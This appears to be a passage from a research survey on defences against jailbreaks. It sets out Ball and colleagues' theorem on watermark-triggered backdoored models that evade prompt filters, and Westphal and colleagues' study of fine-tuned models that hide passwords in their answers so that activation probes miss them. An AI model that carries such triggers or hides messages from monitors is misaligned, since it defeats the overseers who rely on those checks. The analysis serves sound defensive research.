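Ball and colleagues prove a limit on filters that may either reject a prompt or replace it with another from a permitted class, such as prompts with the same meaning. The proof assumes that prompts can carry a watermark, a hidden pattern that someone with the key can find and that survives every permitted edit. Someone can then build a model that gives a harmful answer whenever it detects the pattern and otherwise behaves normally. No efficient filter can tell the marked prompts from innocent ones, so a filter that accepts the innocent prompts also accepts the marked ones, and its edits leave the pattern intact.

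In this proof, unlike in the same work's time-lock puzzle theorem, the attacker and the model share a secret key. The model is specially built, and a white-box defender could read the key from its weights. The pattern only triggers a harmful answer and doesn't let the attacker specify a request. Ball and colleagues note that nobody can yet make a watermark that survives all edits.

Their theorem and Tailor's count are consistent, though neither work connects them. Suppose rewriting reduces every prompt to one of *k* standard forms. A reliable watermark must rarely appear by accident, so any one form has at most a tiny probability *p* of carrying it under a randomly chosen key. The chance that at least one form carries it is then at most *kp*. With 500,000 forms and *p* = 2^−128, this is about one in 10^33. The theorem therefore requires that many different prompts remain after rewriting,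 which is true of free text but not of a short form.

### Restricting leftover variation

A defender can also look where a hidden payload would have to leave a trace. In *Now You (Still) See Me*, Westphal, Douglas and colleagues (2026) studied language models fine-tuned to leak secrets. Such a model reads a four-character password in its prompt and hides it in the wording of an ordinary-looking answer. The defender tries to catch the model by training a probe to reconstruct the password from the model's activations.

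The theory divides the activations into a content part A, which determines what the answer is about, and a leftover part N, which reflects only incidental differences in how the prompt is worded. Let Z be the secret and C the content of the answer. The theorem makes three main assumptions:

- For any given content, A has the same distribution as in an unaltered model, whatever the secret is.
- N is independent of the secret.
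- The receiver can recover the secret from the answer, with at most δ bits of uncertainty left.

Then

I(Z; A, N) − I(Z; A) − I(Z; N) ≥ H(Z|C) − δ

Here I is the information the activations give about the secret, and H(Z|C) is the uncertainty about the secret for someone who knows only the content. The left side measures what A and N reveal together beyond what they reveal separately.

A and N together determine the answer, so together they must contain the secret. A alone reveals nothing about the secret beyond the content, and N alone reveals nothing about it. The secret must therefore lie in their combination, just as the harm in the earlier prompts about gas leaks and alarms lay in the combination of verb and noun.

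This works like a one-time pad, a cipher that needs a random key as long as the message. The leftover variation plays the part of the key, so the model needs enough of it. Westphal and colleagues prove in a second theorem that if N has at most η bits of variation once A is known, then A must reveal at least

H(Z|C) − δ − η

bits about the secret. Their passwords have 95^4 possible values, or 26.3 bits. If the receiver always succeeds, the content reveals nothing about the password and η is 10, at least 16.3 bits must show up in the content part.

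To test this, they took five models with 8 to 14 billion parameters that had learned to hide their secrets from probes. They replaced varied prompts with 2,000 that followed one template, "Can you help me [DO] my [THING]?" As the share of template prompts rose, the probes reconstructed the secrets better, and both a linear probe and a small neural network then detected all five models. The models still transmitted 52% to 77% of the passwords perfectly, close to their rate on varied prompts, so restricting the prompts made the secrets detectable without stopping their transmission.

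The experiment's results are consistent with the theorem but don't confirm its mechanism. Westphal and colleagues didn't measure η, and real activations don't divide neatly into two parts. Prompts that all follow one template also contain less irrelevant variation, which could explain some of the probes' improvement. The researchers compared each altered model with its original under the same conditions, which mattered because probes could recover much of the password even from the unaltered models when only the password varied. The theorem also doesn't show that the secret is undetectable on varied prompts, since a sufficiently capable detector that reads both parts can still recover it.

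### What carries over to prompts

The first theorem doesn't describe an ordinary jailbreak. A jailbreaker doesn't control the model's weights, so the model hasn't learned to hide anything from a probe. The model must also work out what the request is before it can answer, whereas the passwords were unrelated to the content of the answers.

The bit count carries over under the same assumptions. If an attacker somehow made one of a million equally likely requests invisible in the content part, the leftover part would need at least 20 bits of variation. Three to six tokens of ordinary text supply that much at the entropies *STEAD* reports, so asking users to write shorter or plainer prompts would make no difference. To remove enough variation, a defender would have to impose something close to a fixed template.

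A developer can do that in testing even if customers would never accept it. When a probe misses a suspected jailbreak, the developer can keep the jailbreak's wording fixed, insert thousands of harmful and harmless requests, and train a new probe on the activations. Wu and Wei's paired prompts followed a similar design. If the new probe separates the requests, the activations contained information that the original probe failed to use. If the new probe also fails, the information might still be there for a more capable probe to find.
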